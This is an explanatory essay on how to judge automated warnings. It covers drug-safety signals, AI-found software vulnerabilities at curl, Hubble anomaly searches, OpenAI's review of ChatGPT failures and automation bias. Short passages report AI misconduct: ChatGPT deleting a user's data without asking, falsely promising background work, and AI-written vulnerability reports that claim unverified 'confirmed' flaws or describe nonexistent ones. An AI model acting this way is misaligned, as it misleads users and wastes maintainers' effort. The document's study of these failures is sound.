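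Their caution was reasonable, because a longer QT interval is a warning sign and most people who have one come to no harm. *Cardiac Event Risk Similar Among Patients on One or Two QT-Prolonging Medications* (Bartelt, Sandberg and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research arm of a health-records company, found similar rates of ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm in the heart's lower chambers) in patients on one such drug and patients on two. Doctors may avoid giving a second drug to people at high risk, so this does not prove that the second drug is safe, but it does make it risky to infer deaths from a QT interval that is milliseconds longer.

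The first large study of what happened to patients came seven years later. In *Ceftriaxone and the Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia, Cardiac Arrest, and Death*, Bai, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) followed 31,152 people in 13 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, who received both ceftriaxone and a proton pump inhibitor, the class of stomach drugs that includes lansoprazole. The researchers compared those on lansoprazole with those on other drugs in the class.

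| | Lansoprazole (3,747 patients) | Other stomach drugs (27,405 patients) | Difference | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular arrhythmia or cardiac arrest | 126 (3.4%) | 319 (1.2%) | 2.2 points | 1.7 points |
| Death in hospital | 746 (19.9%) | 2,762 (10.1%) | 9.8 points | 7.4 points |

The adjustment was needed because the two groups differed from the start. The researchers used each patient's recorded age, illnesses, test results, hospital and other medicines to estimate the probability e that the patient would receive lansoprazole. They gave each lansoprazole patient a weight of 1 − e and every other patient a weight of e. These weights give the most influence to patients who could plausibly have received either drug, and they make the groups match on the average of every recorded factor.

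Taken at face value, the adjusted figures mean one extra arrhythmia or cardiac arrest for every 59 patients on lansoprazole, and one extra death for every 14.

### Why so many deaths?

The second figure is hard to reconcile with the proposed mechanism. If the drugs kill by disturbing the heart's rhythm, the extra deaths should come from extra arrhythmias and cardiac arrests. But for every 1,000 patients on lansoprazole, there were 17 extra arrhythmias or arrests and 74 extra deaths. About three quarters of the patients who had such an event died, so the 17 events would account for about 13 deaths. The other 61 or so need a different explanation.

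Part of the gap arises because death was more than eight times as common as the rhythm events in the comparison group, so a smaller proportional increase in deaths can still produce more additional cases. After adjustment, the risk of an arrhythmia or cardiac arrest was 2.2 times as high with lansoprazole, and the risk of death was 1.6 times as high. The larger ratio for the outcome more directly related to the heart is some support for a real interaction, but it does not explain how the drugs would cause the other 61 deaths.

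Hospitals may also have failed to record some fatal arrhythmias. If a frail patient with a do-not-resuscitate order dies suddenly overnight, staff may record the death but not a cardiac arrest. But this would explain the whole gap only if the hospitals had missed more than four in five of the extra fatal events.

Confounding more likely explains most of it. A confounder is a factor that makes people more likely both to receive a drug and to suffer the outcome, so the drug appears to cause harm that would have happened anyway. The Ontario patients on lansoprazole were clearly sicker in the unadjusted data.

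| Before adjustment | Lansoprazole | Other stomach drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Came from a long-term care home | 15.3% | 5.8% |
| In intensive care before receiving the drugs | 9.3% | 1.9% |
| Admitted for aspiration (food or fluid in the lungs) | 11.2% | 2.6% |

Bai and colleagues adjusted for all three, but the pattern suggests a related factor, difficulty swallowing, that they did not record. Lansoprazole comes as a tablet that dissolves in the mouth. *Unexpected Sudden Deaths Following the Co-administration of Ceftriaxone and Lansoprazole* (Harada, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Japan it is the only drug of its class in this form, which makes it popular for older adults. In an intensive care trial, *Comparison of the enteral and intravenous lansoprazole pharmacodynamic responses* (2008), staff mixed the tablet with water and gave it through a feeding tube to patients on ventilators.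 If Ontario doctors chose lansoprazole for similar reasons, they were choosing it for people who were more likely to die.

To gauge how strong a hidden confounder would have to be, Bai and colleagues calculated an "E-value" from the risk ratio RR:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For deaths, RR is 1.6 and E is 2.6. To account for all the excess deaths, an unrecorded factor would need to be about 2.6 times as common among lansoprazole patients and multiply the risk of death by about 2.6, beyond the factors the researchers had adjusted for. They considered this unlikely. But the three recorded factors in the table were between 2.6 and 4.9 times as common in the lansoprazole group, so an imbalance of that size would not be unusual here.

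A hidden factor could also explain most, but not all, of the excess. As an invented example, suppose that 40% of lansoprazole patients and 15% of the others had trouble swallowing, and that this tripled the risk of death. Trouble swallowing would then raise the average risk by a factor of 1 + 0.40 × 2 = 1.8 in the lansoprazole group and 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 1.3 in the other. That alone would make the death rate 1.8 / 1.3 ≈ 1.4 times as high in the lansoprazole group, and the excess due to the drug would fall from 7.4 points to under 3. An excess of that size would be much easier to reconcile with 1.7 points of rhythm events.

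Bai and colleagues accept that confounding may explain part of the gap in deaths, and they warn that newly discovered associations are often inflated.

The excess in rhythm events is more believable, but the evidence for it also has weaknesses. Only 8 of the 126 events in the lansoprazole group were recorded as ventricular arrhythmias, the outcome the cell experiment most directly predicts. The other 118 were cardiac arrests, which have many causes in people with severe infections. The hospital data included no ECGs or event dates, so the researchers could not check whether a long QT interval came first, or even whether every event followed the drugs. However, more than 84% of patients started treatment within a day of admission, and an analysis restricted to them gave similar results. Lansoprazole patients also stayed in the hospital longer, a median of 12.6 days compared with 7.0, which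 left more time for an event to occur.

The study also had no equivalent of the cefuroxime control. Every patient took ceftriaxone, so the study compares lansoprazole with similar drugs but cannot show that ceftriaxone contributed to the difference in deaths. Researchers could test this by making the same comparison among patients on another antibiotic. If lansoprazole patients died more often there too, the cause would be lansoprazole itself or the kind of people who receive it, rather than the interaction.

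### Later evidence

Harada and colleagues cite one apparent replication by Mitsuboshi and co-workers, who used a large Japanese hospital database and also found more ventricular arrhythmias and cardiac arrests with the combination. Finding the same pattern in a second country makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does less to rule out confounding, since the dissolving tablet is also popular with older patients in Japan.

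Harada and colleagues reviewed 146 sudden deaths over ten years at one Japanese hospital and found that three of the patients had received both drugs in their last 24 hours. All three were on dialysis, and their ECGs showed no ventricular arrhythmia when staff found them. Nobody can tell whether three is a high number without knowing how many patients took both drugs and survived.

A later study, *Real-world evaluation of ceftriaxone-related safety events*, compared ceftriaxone with other antibiotics of its family across a large healthcare system and found similarly low rates of cardiac arrest and other emergencies. This was not a failure to replicate the interaction, because the study did not test the flagged pair. The ceftriaxone patients who took a stomach drug took pantoprazole, one of the safer alternatives in the Ontario study.

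In the commentary *A Cautionary Tale of Combination Ceftriaxone and Lansoprazole* (2025), pharmacists asked whether the warning applies to children and found little literature beyond the 2016 and 2023 studies. Nobody had published a report of a child harmed by the combination. This did not reassure them, because a doctor who has never heard of the interaction is unlikely to suspect it. At their own hospital, 335 of 230,212 admissions over ten years involved both drugs, so each doctor would see few cases.

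The clinical trial that Roden proposed does not appear to have taken place, and neither drug's label appears to have changed in response to the finding. Bai and colleagues still suggest that doctors switch patients to another stomach drug, because doctors can do so without waiting for proof.

On this evidence, the two drugs together probably lengthen the QT interval and may plausibly cause some additional cardiac arrests. They are unlikely to cause anything close to one death in 14 patients. The 2016 flag has proved a good reason to investigate, but ten years later nobody can reliably estimate the risk.

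### How often routine screening finds something

Lorberbaum and colleagues published a success, but a regulator cannot tell from one success how many similar searches would fail. Norén, Donegan and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*, review what happened when organisations tried such searches. The team includes staff from regulators and drug companies.

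Drug-safety organisations first detect signals, usually from individual reports of side effects. An expert then validates the signals, quickly closing any that concern a known side effect, have an obvious alternative cause or rest on bad data. The organisation ranks the remaining signals by urgency and assesses the most important ones in depth, using all the evidence it can find.

Routine health records could improve detection because they do not depend on anyone suspecting a drug. A heart attack in a 70-year-old rarely prompts a doctor to report a side effect, but it will be in the patient's record. But records also contain many coincidences. EU-ADR, a European project, found that searching a network of electronic health records produced a higher rate of false positives than searching side-effect reports.

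Another European project, PROTECT, tested the whole process on British primary care records. Reviewers examined about 500 statistical signals and closed more than 400 at validation. They assessed a small selection of the rest and found inappropriate prescriptions and delayed diagnoses, but no new adverse reaction.

Some of the 400 closed signals were correct but useless for discovery, because they pointed to side effects that were already known. All 400 still took up reviewers' time. The reviewers assessed only some of the signals that survived, so the others could include a real discovery.

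The FDA has run three such searches in Sentinel, its system for monitoring drugs through health data. They covered semaglutide (for diabetes and obesity), erenumab (for preventing migraine), and filgrastim (for raising white blood cell counts). Reviewers judged that none of the statistical alerts was a new signal, and the pattern of alerts matched what doctors already knew about the drugs.

That match is modest evidence that the method works on known reactions. The lack of new signals is harder to interpret, because nobody knows whether these drugs have undiscovered side effects that the search missed. Norén and colleagues warn that good scores on long-established reactions may not carry over to emerging ones, because people report and record the two differently. Few test sets include the dates needed to check whether a method would have flagged a reaction before it was known.

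Of more than 2,400 drug-safety signals between 1986 and 2019, only 2.9%, or about 70, rested on epidemiological data such as health records. In most of those, researchers were using the data to examine a signal that had first appeared elsewhere, so fewer than 35 could have begun with the data. However, most organisations still rely mainly on individual reports, so the low share partly reflects how rarely they have used other methods and does not measure how often a search succeeds.

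The Columbia project had advantages that a general screen lacks. It looked for one serious harm that had a known mechanism, appeared in hospital records as a standard measurement and could be tested on cells in a laboratory. *High-Throughput Assessment of Real-World Medication Effects on QT Interval Prolongation* describes another search for the same harm. That search confirmed drugs already known to cause it and proposed new ones. A general screen compares a drug with thousands of possible diagnoses, and many of them have no comparable laboratory test.

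### What machine learning adds

Newer methods can use more information about each patient. *A discovery and verification approach to pharmacovigilance using electronic healthcare data* (Dijkstra, Schink and colleagues, 2024) combined two machine-learning methods with two established statistical ones and applied them to German health insurance records. One machine-learning method, random forest, averages many decision trees and can detect complicated patterns. The other, LASSO, considers many variables at once and discards those that add little.

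The team wanted to find unknown side effects of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each of three methods ranked 3,795 diagnosis codes by how strongly it linked them to the drug. The researchers then added up each code's ranks, a procedure called a Borda count, and placed the code with the lowest total first. In their example with five candidates, one that all three methods rank second scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. It places ahead of a candidate that two methods rank first and the third method ranks last, which scores 1 + 1 + 5 = 7.

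Combining methods protects against the gaps in any single one. Three of the four methods ranked acute cystitis, a bladder infection, in the top 2% of the list, while LASSO left it out of the top 10%. But a Borda count favors results that several methods rank highly, so a danger that only one method can detect will rank lower on the combined list, and an unfamiliar danger might well be one that only one method can detect.

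The top entries on the combined list were mostly unsurprising. Bleeding in the stomach or gut, a known risk of such drugs, ranked third, and several other entries were conditions that bleeding can cause. Rectal cancer ranked sixth, perhaps because bleeding on the drug leads doctors to find existing tumours. Dijkstra and colleagues expected known reactions to dominate the top ranks, with unknown ones further down, so they relied on a committee of pharmacologists, physicians and statisticians, who picked out four possible new reactions: liver injury, cystitis, seizures and sepsis.

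These were signals, at about the same stage as the Columbia pairs before the laboratory work. The ranking is quick to compute, but checking a signal properly takes a separate study designed to deal with confounding. Dijkstra and colleagues write that doing this for every signal is not feasible. A better algorithm would help most if it gave the committee fewer coincidental signals to review.

Few results from 2025 and 2026 could show whether machine learning has done this. In October 2025, Norén and colleagues still found surprisingly few public examples of organisations detecting a signal in health records during routine work and then taking regulatory action on it.

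## What changes when a warning can be checked cheaply?

Ten years after the Columbia team flagged ceftriaxone and lansoprazole, researchers still do not know how dangerous the combination is. A warning about a software flaw is easier to check, because a programmer can often run the software on a spare computer and see whether it fails. She does not need to trust the source of the warning to do this, so even a system with a poor record might be useful to her.

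How poor the record can be depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a share p of a system's flags are real (its positive predictive value), checking one flag costs c, and finding a real hazard in time is worth B. On average, checking pays if

pB > c, or p > c/B.

If a check takes two hours and a missed flaw would take 200 hours to repair later, checking saves time on average as long as more than one flag in a hundred is real. The calculation assumes that the check gives the right answer and does no harm, and that somebody has two hours to spare.

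### How a failing test confirms a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to do harm, while an ordinary bug only makes a program misbehave. A good report of either includes a reproducer, a small file or program that should make the fault appear.

The software's maintainers build the version named in the report on an isolated machine and run the reproducer. If the reported fault is a memory error, they can add a checking tool that stops the program at the first invalid access and prints the line of code responsible. If the fault is a wrong result rather than a crash, they write a test that compares the actual result with the correct one. After fixing the code, they run the reproducer again. If the failure has gone and the other tests still pass, the report was probably right about the cause.

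A check like this can make a report credible even when most reports from the same source are false. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of 10,000 reports are genuine, and that the predicted failure appears for 90% of the genuine reports and 0.1% of the false ones. Maintainers would see about 450 failures from genuine reports and 10 from false ones, so a report that passes the check has a 98% chance of being right. If the reproducer doesn't trigger the failure, the report is probably wrong, though the maintainer's computer may differ from the reporter's in a way that hides the fault.

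### Two counts of the same kind of warning

Anthropic has published the largest set of results. In spring 2026, about 50 partner organisations were using its model Claude Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public, to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also describes the company's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity.

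Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 reports. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the high or critical rating. The model was usually right that a flaw existed but less reliable in rating its severity. Anthropic projects from these rates that the scan has found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That projection holds only if the checked reports are typical of the rest, and the company does not explain how it chose them.

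Some partners' results are harder to dismiss because they led to fixes, and developers seldom change code to fix a fault that doesn't exist. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

The record looks different to the maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and has an estimated 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes counts of the reports his team receives. *curl bug-bounty stats* (Stenberg, 2024) covers the years when most reports came from people hoping for a cash reward. VulnCheck, a security company, reports the outcome of a scan of curl with Mythos Preview. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* covers a batch of reports that arrived in November 2026 from a newer Anthropic scanning service.

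| Reports to curl | Assessed | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward programme, to October 2024 | 476 | 73 (15%) | 92 (19%) | 311 (65%) |
| Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

The Mythos report listed all five of its findings as "confirmed". *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes Stenberg, who found the word a little amusing because only the AI had confirmed them. Five findings are too few to estimate a rate, but they show why it matters who confirms a finding.

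Anthropic's 90.6% and curl's 11% may be closer than they look. In the November batch, 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, described a real fault in the code. The curl team mostly disputed whether the faults were dangerous. Stenberg writes that many AI reports combine options in sequences that no real application is likely to use. The reproducer works and the program misbehaves, but nobody would be harmed. In the terms used earlier, such a fault is an anomaly and not a hazard. Running the program cannot settle which it is, so somebody has to judge how people use curl. That judgement can change over time, as the team has raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities and now files as bugs some faults that it would once have counted as vulnerabilities.

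One of the 45 reports treated curl's correct behaviour as a flaw, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability the report described. A test checks software against its author's idea of the right result, so a maintainer who didn't know the software could have run a test based on that report and wrongly confirmed it.

Five months into the project, VulnCheck went through Anthropic's ledger of findings and counted 202 that maintainers had fixed and a larger number that were withdrawn or duplicates. It therefore questions Anthropic's later claim that 91.4% of the findings were real. The ledger isn't enough to decide whether that claim is right, since a duplicate may be a genuine flaw that somebody else reported first. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complains that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic asks readers to trust it instead of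 releasing details. Anthropic argues that details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, and the industry's custom is to wait up to 90 days before releasing them. That is a sound reason for delay, but until the fixes are out, only the few people who hold a report can easily check it, and everyone else has to take the 91.4% figure on trust.

### The people who do the checking

In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", machine-written text about problems that did not exist. About 5% of all reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The team had seven members, and Stenberg said that assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved more than one of them.

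The effort needed to find one real hazard is c/p, where c is the effort per check and p is the share of flags that are real. If each report took curl's team ten hours (an invented figure), the team would have spent about 65 hours per vulnerability at the earlier rate of 15%, and 200 hours at 5%. When curl ended its cash rewards, LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program* quoted Stenberg's complaint about "time and energy that is completely wasted". Sending a false report takes almost no effort, and in 2025 curl's maintainers did nearly all of the checking.

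Stenberg writes that slop reports to curl have practically disappeared since spring 2026, although AI had some part in every one of the hundreds of reports the project received in the months before November. These reports often include a working reproducer, which used to be difficult for reporters to write and now takes "a prompt or two". Maintainers still have to read hundreds of lines of repetitive explanation to find it.

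The workload did not fall when the reports improved. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, says reports arrived at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. Most still did not describe a vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, describes a week in which seven reports led to one vulnerability, and notes that several recent reports had been about unclear documentation. In another week, described in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, a security engineer who was presumably using OpenAI's models submitted 22 issues, and the team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability.

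The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so its members could recover. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) was written after they came back, with 22 fixes waiting for the October release. Later that month, the project began asking people to post less serious reports in public, partly so that outsiders could help assess them. Other projects are under similar strain. Anthropic says that some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly, and that by late May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had disclosed to them, leaving the rest still hazardous.

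Even so, the safety gains have justified the checking. The reward programme found 81 genuine vulnerabilities between 2019 and July 2025, and the project had confirmed the same number from all sources in 2026 by November. Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore AI reports, because some describe real flaws and ignoring those would leave curl's users exposed. He is less sure about the November scanner, whose findings were accurate but mostly trivial. He writes that the project may reconsider taking part if that continues.

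### Odd galaxies in the Hubble archive

Sometimes a person can check a flagged case by looking at a picture. O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, searched small images from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive for unusual objects. Like unknown dangers, these objects are very rare and there are few examples to learn from, though none of them is a hazard.

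The astronomers started with three labelled images of edge-on protoplanetary disks, which are disks of gas and dust around young stars, seen from the side. They trained their program, AnomalyMatch, on these, on labelled images of ordinary objects and on a large unlabelled set. The program then scored other images from 0 to 1. The astronomers checked and labelled the highest-scoring images, then trained the program again. Other strange objects kept scoring highly, so they widened the search. The final training set had 375 anomalies and 1,025 ordinary images.

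Scoring all 99.6 million images in the archive, too many for an astronomer to look through, took two and a half days. The astronomers took the 5,000 images with the highest scores and removed repeats, which left 1,339 objects, few enough for one person to sort. O'Ryan classified each one from its appearance and any published work about it. He judged 163 to be ordinary, so 1,176 of the 1,339 flagged objects, or 88%, were unusual.

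Press reports give slightly larger numbers. In *Neural network detects 800+ rare cosmic phenomena in historical Hubble archives*, Maruccia reports around 1,400 confirmed anomalies, 800 of them previously undocumented. O'Ryan and Gómez count 810 objects that they could not find in the literature, but these are drawn from all 1,339 objects, including the ordinary ones. Their breakdown by class, which does not quite match their total, suggests about 750 undocumented anomalies. "Confirmed" is also too strong for the possible gravitational lenses, where one galaxy's gravity bends the light of another behind it, because they remain candidates until somebody models them or observes them again.

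About four in five of the anomalies belonged to kinds that astronomers already have names for, and more than half were merging galaxies. These are new instances of known kinds, like the overheating bearing at Tufanbeyli. AnomalyMatch also gave high scores to a lensed quasar, a distant bright galactic core that appears as several points of light, before anyone had labelled an example, which is a better sign of generality. The astronomers added one to the training set and found four more, though other researchers had already documented all five. The program found no new examples of the disks that started the search.

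O'Ryan could not classify 43 of the objects, and none of them appears in the literature. They show that the program can draw attention to things its users have no category for, but they are not 43 new kinds of object. O'Ryan and Gómez say that some may not be galaxies and may lie outside their expertise, and that many could be jellyfish galaxies, which trail streams of gas, in an unusual setting. The flags that are easiest to check tend to be the least novel. Astronomers can recognise a merger at a glance because they know what mergers look like, but they have nothing to compare an unfamiliar object to, so the next step is a specialist or more telescope time.

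### Failures that show up in users' reactions

OpenAI has tried to find failures in ChatGPT that nobody had thought to test for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, starts from the idea that people react when a model lets them down, even if they never say what went wrong. Reasoning models, which she calls AI judges, read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it and look for places where the user's mood gets worse. The judges then consider whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, and explain the problem, using quotations as evidence. Models then group the results into common themes.

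In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted the rows without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user lost all the data. In another, ChatGPT kept promising to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. A reviewer can check flags like these by reading the conversation, with no risk to anyone. But the harm has already happened, so flagging it can only protect later users.

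Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as other conversations to break OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. They are therefore a useful place to start looking, but Sheahan does not give the underlying rates. If 1% of other conversations broke the rules, about 2% of these would, and a judge would have to examine them to rule out the other 98%.

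Sheahan tested the judges on a set of real conversations and deliberately provoked failures that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 came closer to the experts' severity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 7, than the older o3 and o1, and it had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Problem cases were more common in this set than in ordinary use, so a smaller share of flags would probably be correct in practice. The judges also picked out differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that users and OpenAI had already noticed, such as GPT-5's cooler tone, but this is stronger evidence that they can detect known failures than unknown ones.

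Sheahan does not report how many flags from real use people later confirmed, or how many revealed a kind of failure new to OpenAI. Most of her examples break a rule the company had already written down. The search also starts from drops in a user's mood, so it may miss conversations in which the user is delighted with flattering but dangerous advice.

### Silence, and dangers nobody can safely test

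Easy checks cover only the problems a system flags. The Mythos scan of curl produced five findings and one vulnerability, but this short list did not mean that little else was wrong. By 12 June the project had 18 vulnerabilities waiting for announcement, and in October it had 22, including one that Stenberg rated as high in severity, a rating the project had used only twice since 2021. Some of these flaws may have entered the code after the scan, so the scan did not necessarily miss them all.

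To measure how many hazards a system misses, people have to check cases it did not flag, which takes a lot of work when hazards are rare. O'Ryan and Gómez looked at some ordinary Hubble images to train AnomalyMatch, but they report no systematic search for anomalies among images ranked below the top 5,000. If one in 10,000 of those lower-scoring images contained an anomaly, AnomalyMatch would have missed nearly 10,000. An astronomer who inspected 1,000 of them at random would still have a 90% chance of finding nothing. Each image would take no more effort to check than a flagged one, but the astronomer would have to inspect about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one anomaly.

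People can also copy software and archived images and test the copy, which they cannot do with most physical systems. A doctor can look again at a spot that an AI system has marked on an existing scan, but a biopsy to identify it carries risks for the patient. Fuel depot staff cannot release a cloud of petrol vapour to see how violently it explodes, but they can burn a small amount on a test site or simulate the cloud, just as the Columbia team tested its two drugs on cells. With a safe substitute, however, they can usually answer only a narrower question than the one the warning raised, and they may have to decide whether to shut a valve before they have even that answer.

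## How do operators decide on a warning they cannot test?

Suppose an AI system at a chemical plant flags the coming night shift as hazardous. The operator has no second plant on which to test the warning, and the shift starts in an hour. The operator can run the plant at reduced output or carry on as normal.

In the simplest case, the precaution costs C and fully prevents a loss L. If p is the probability that the flag is right, carrying on costs pL on average, so the operator should take the precaution if

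pL > C, or p > C/L.

The rule for checking software reports had the same form, but the programmer spent effort to find out whether a report was right. An operator who pays for protection may never find out whether the plant needed it.

### Acting on a flag that is usually wrong

Suppose one shift in 10,000 is hazardous, and the system has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. A million shifts would divide as follows.

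| | Hazardous shifts | Safe shifts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No flag | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

The positive predictive value is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. If the precaution costs 50,000 and the loss would be 20 million, the threshold for acting, C/L, is 0.25%. The operator should act on the flag because 0.9% is above that threshold, even though about 111 of every 112 flags are false. Acting on 112 flags costs 5.6 million and prevents, on average, one loss of 20 million. Taking the same precaution on every shift would waste money, because the chance of a hazard on an average shift is only 0.01%.

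If the precaution would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 0.5%, which is still below the probability for this flag. C also has to include any harm the precaution does, such as the risks of shutting down and restarting equipment. An owner who would go bankrupt after losing 20 million has reason to act at a probability below the rule's threshold.

### When nobody knows the rates

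For an undocumented hazard, engineers can measure the false-alarm rate but not the sensitivity or how common the hazard is. The chance that a flag is right depends heavily on both unknowns. The table shows this chance for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Sensitivity | 1 shift in 1,000 is hazardous | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.3% | 0.89% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
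| 1% | 0.10% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

Only three of the nine values are above the 0.25% threshold. In the bottom row, the system flags hazardous and safe shifts equally often, as with the cracked bolt that affected no sensor readings, so the operator learns nothing from a flag.

The operator only needs to judge which side of the threshold the rates fall on. With a sensitivity of 90%, acting is worthwhile if more than about one shift in 36,000 is hazardous. With a sensitivity of 10%, more than one in 4,000 must be.

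A plant's history can help estimate one of the two unknowns, how often undocumented hazards arise. With three shifts a day, a plant works about 33,000 shifts in thirty years. If engineers traced three serious accidents in that time to causes missing from the hazard log, the rate would be roughly one in 11,000 shifts. Three accidents are too few for a reliable estimate, and they leave out hazards that did no harm. The history is less useful for estimating sensitivity unless the system was running when those hazards arose. If a flag does not indicate what is wrong, the operator also has to guess L.

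Day-to-day experience is a poor substitute for these estimates. At the rates in the first example, this plant would get about 11 flags a year and one correct flag every ten years. After five years, the staff would have seen about 55 false alarms, with a 61% chance of having seen no correct flags. The rule would still favour acting on the next flag, but staff who relied on experience would probably have stopped acting on flags by then, especially since a precaution that works can make a correct flag look like another false alarm.

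### Following advice that is wrong

People do not apply the rule consistently. They may stop paying attention to a system's output, or they may accept it too readily, which researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that divides automation bias into errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where they miss problems the system did not flag.

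Most experiments measure errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was accurate in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Of the 138 radiologists, 27.5% misdiagnosed both cases with wrong advice, as did 41.7% of the 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine.

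The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. An operator's stated scepticism about AI may therefore be a poor guide to how they will respond to a flag. The experiment had no group working without advice, so some of the errors may reflect difficult X-rays. But the researchers varied which cases came with wrong advice, and physicians did much better when the advice was accurate.

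*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a more extreme result from Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Something similar could happen at a plant where a system has correctly flagged hot bearings for months and then flags a kind of problem it has never been right about.

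People seem to do better when they form their own view before seeing the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI estimate. They switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and from a wrong one to a correct one in another 29. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it is not directly comparable with the X-ray figures. Time pressure did not make switches to a wrong judgement more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

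Whether such advice helps overall depends on how often it is right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants read X-rays before and after seeing an AI's opinion. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the feedback improves accuracy overall if it is right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, the threshold is about 42%. Most flags for undocumented hazards could be right far less often than that, but an operator can still benefit from them because a needless precaution may do much less harm than a missed hazard.

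GPT-4 made something closer to an error of omission in a trial with 758 management consultants. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) describes the trial, which researchers ran with Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson on writing prompts. In one task, the consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a crucial clue.

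| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 with the lesson on prompts | 60% |

On another set of tasks, which suited GPT-4 better, consultants with access to it worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. They had no obvious way to tell which kind of task they had. Operators face the same difficulty, since a warning about an unfamiliar fault can look the same on screen as one about a familiar fault. The consultants' mistake was to stop looking once they had a polished answer. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well find the clue, but it would not obviously prevent that mistake.

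### Training, cues and explanations

General training in AI does not reliably protect people from incorrect AI advice. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients with optional help from GPT-4o. Those who received answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct ones.

Training can also make people sceptical without making them better at telling good advice from bad. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets at West Point with members of the public. The cadets followed incorrect advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%, but the cadets were no more willing to follow correct advice.

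More specific help has shown some benefit. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not separate the effects of the two aids. No benchmark figure exists for an undocumented hazard, and three models trained on similar text might all lack the same knowledge.

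Explaining why a system raised a flag may help an operator spot a bad reason, but it is less likely to help with these warnings, which by definition the operator cannot easily check. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can increase it otherwise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes raise trust in wrong advice.

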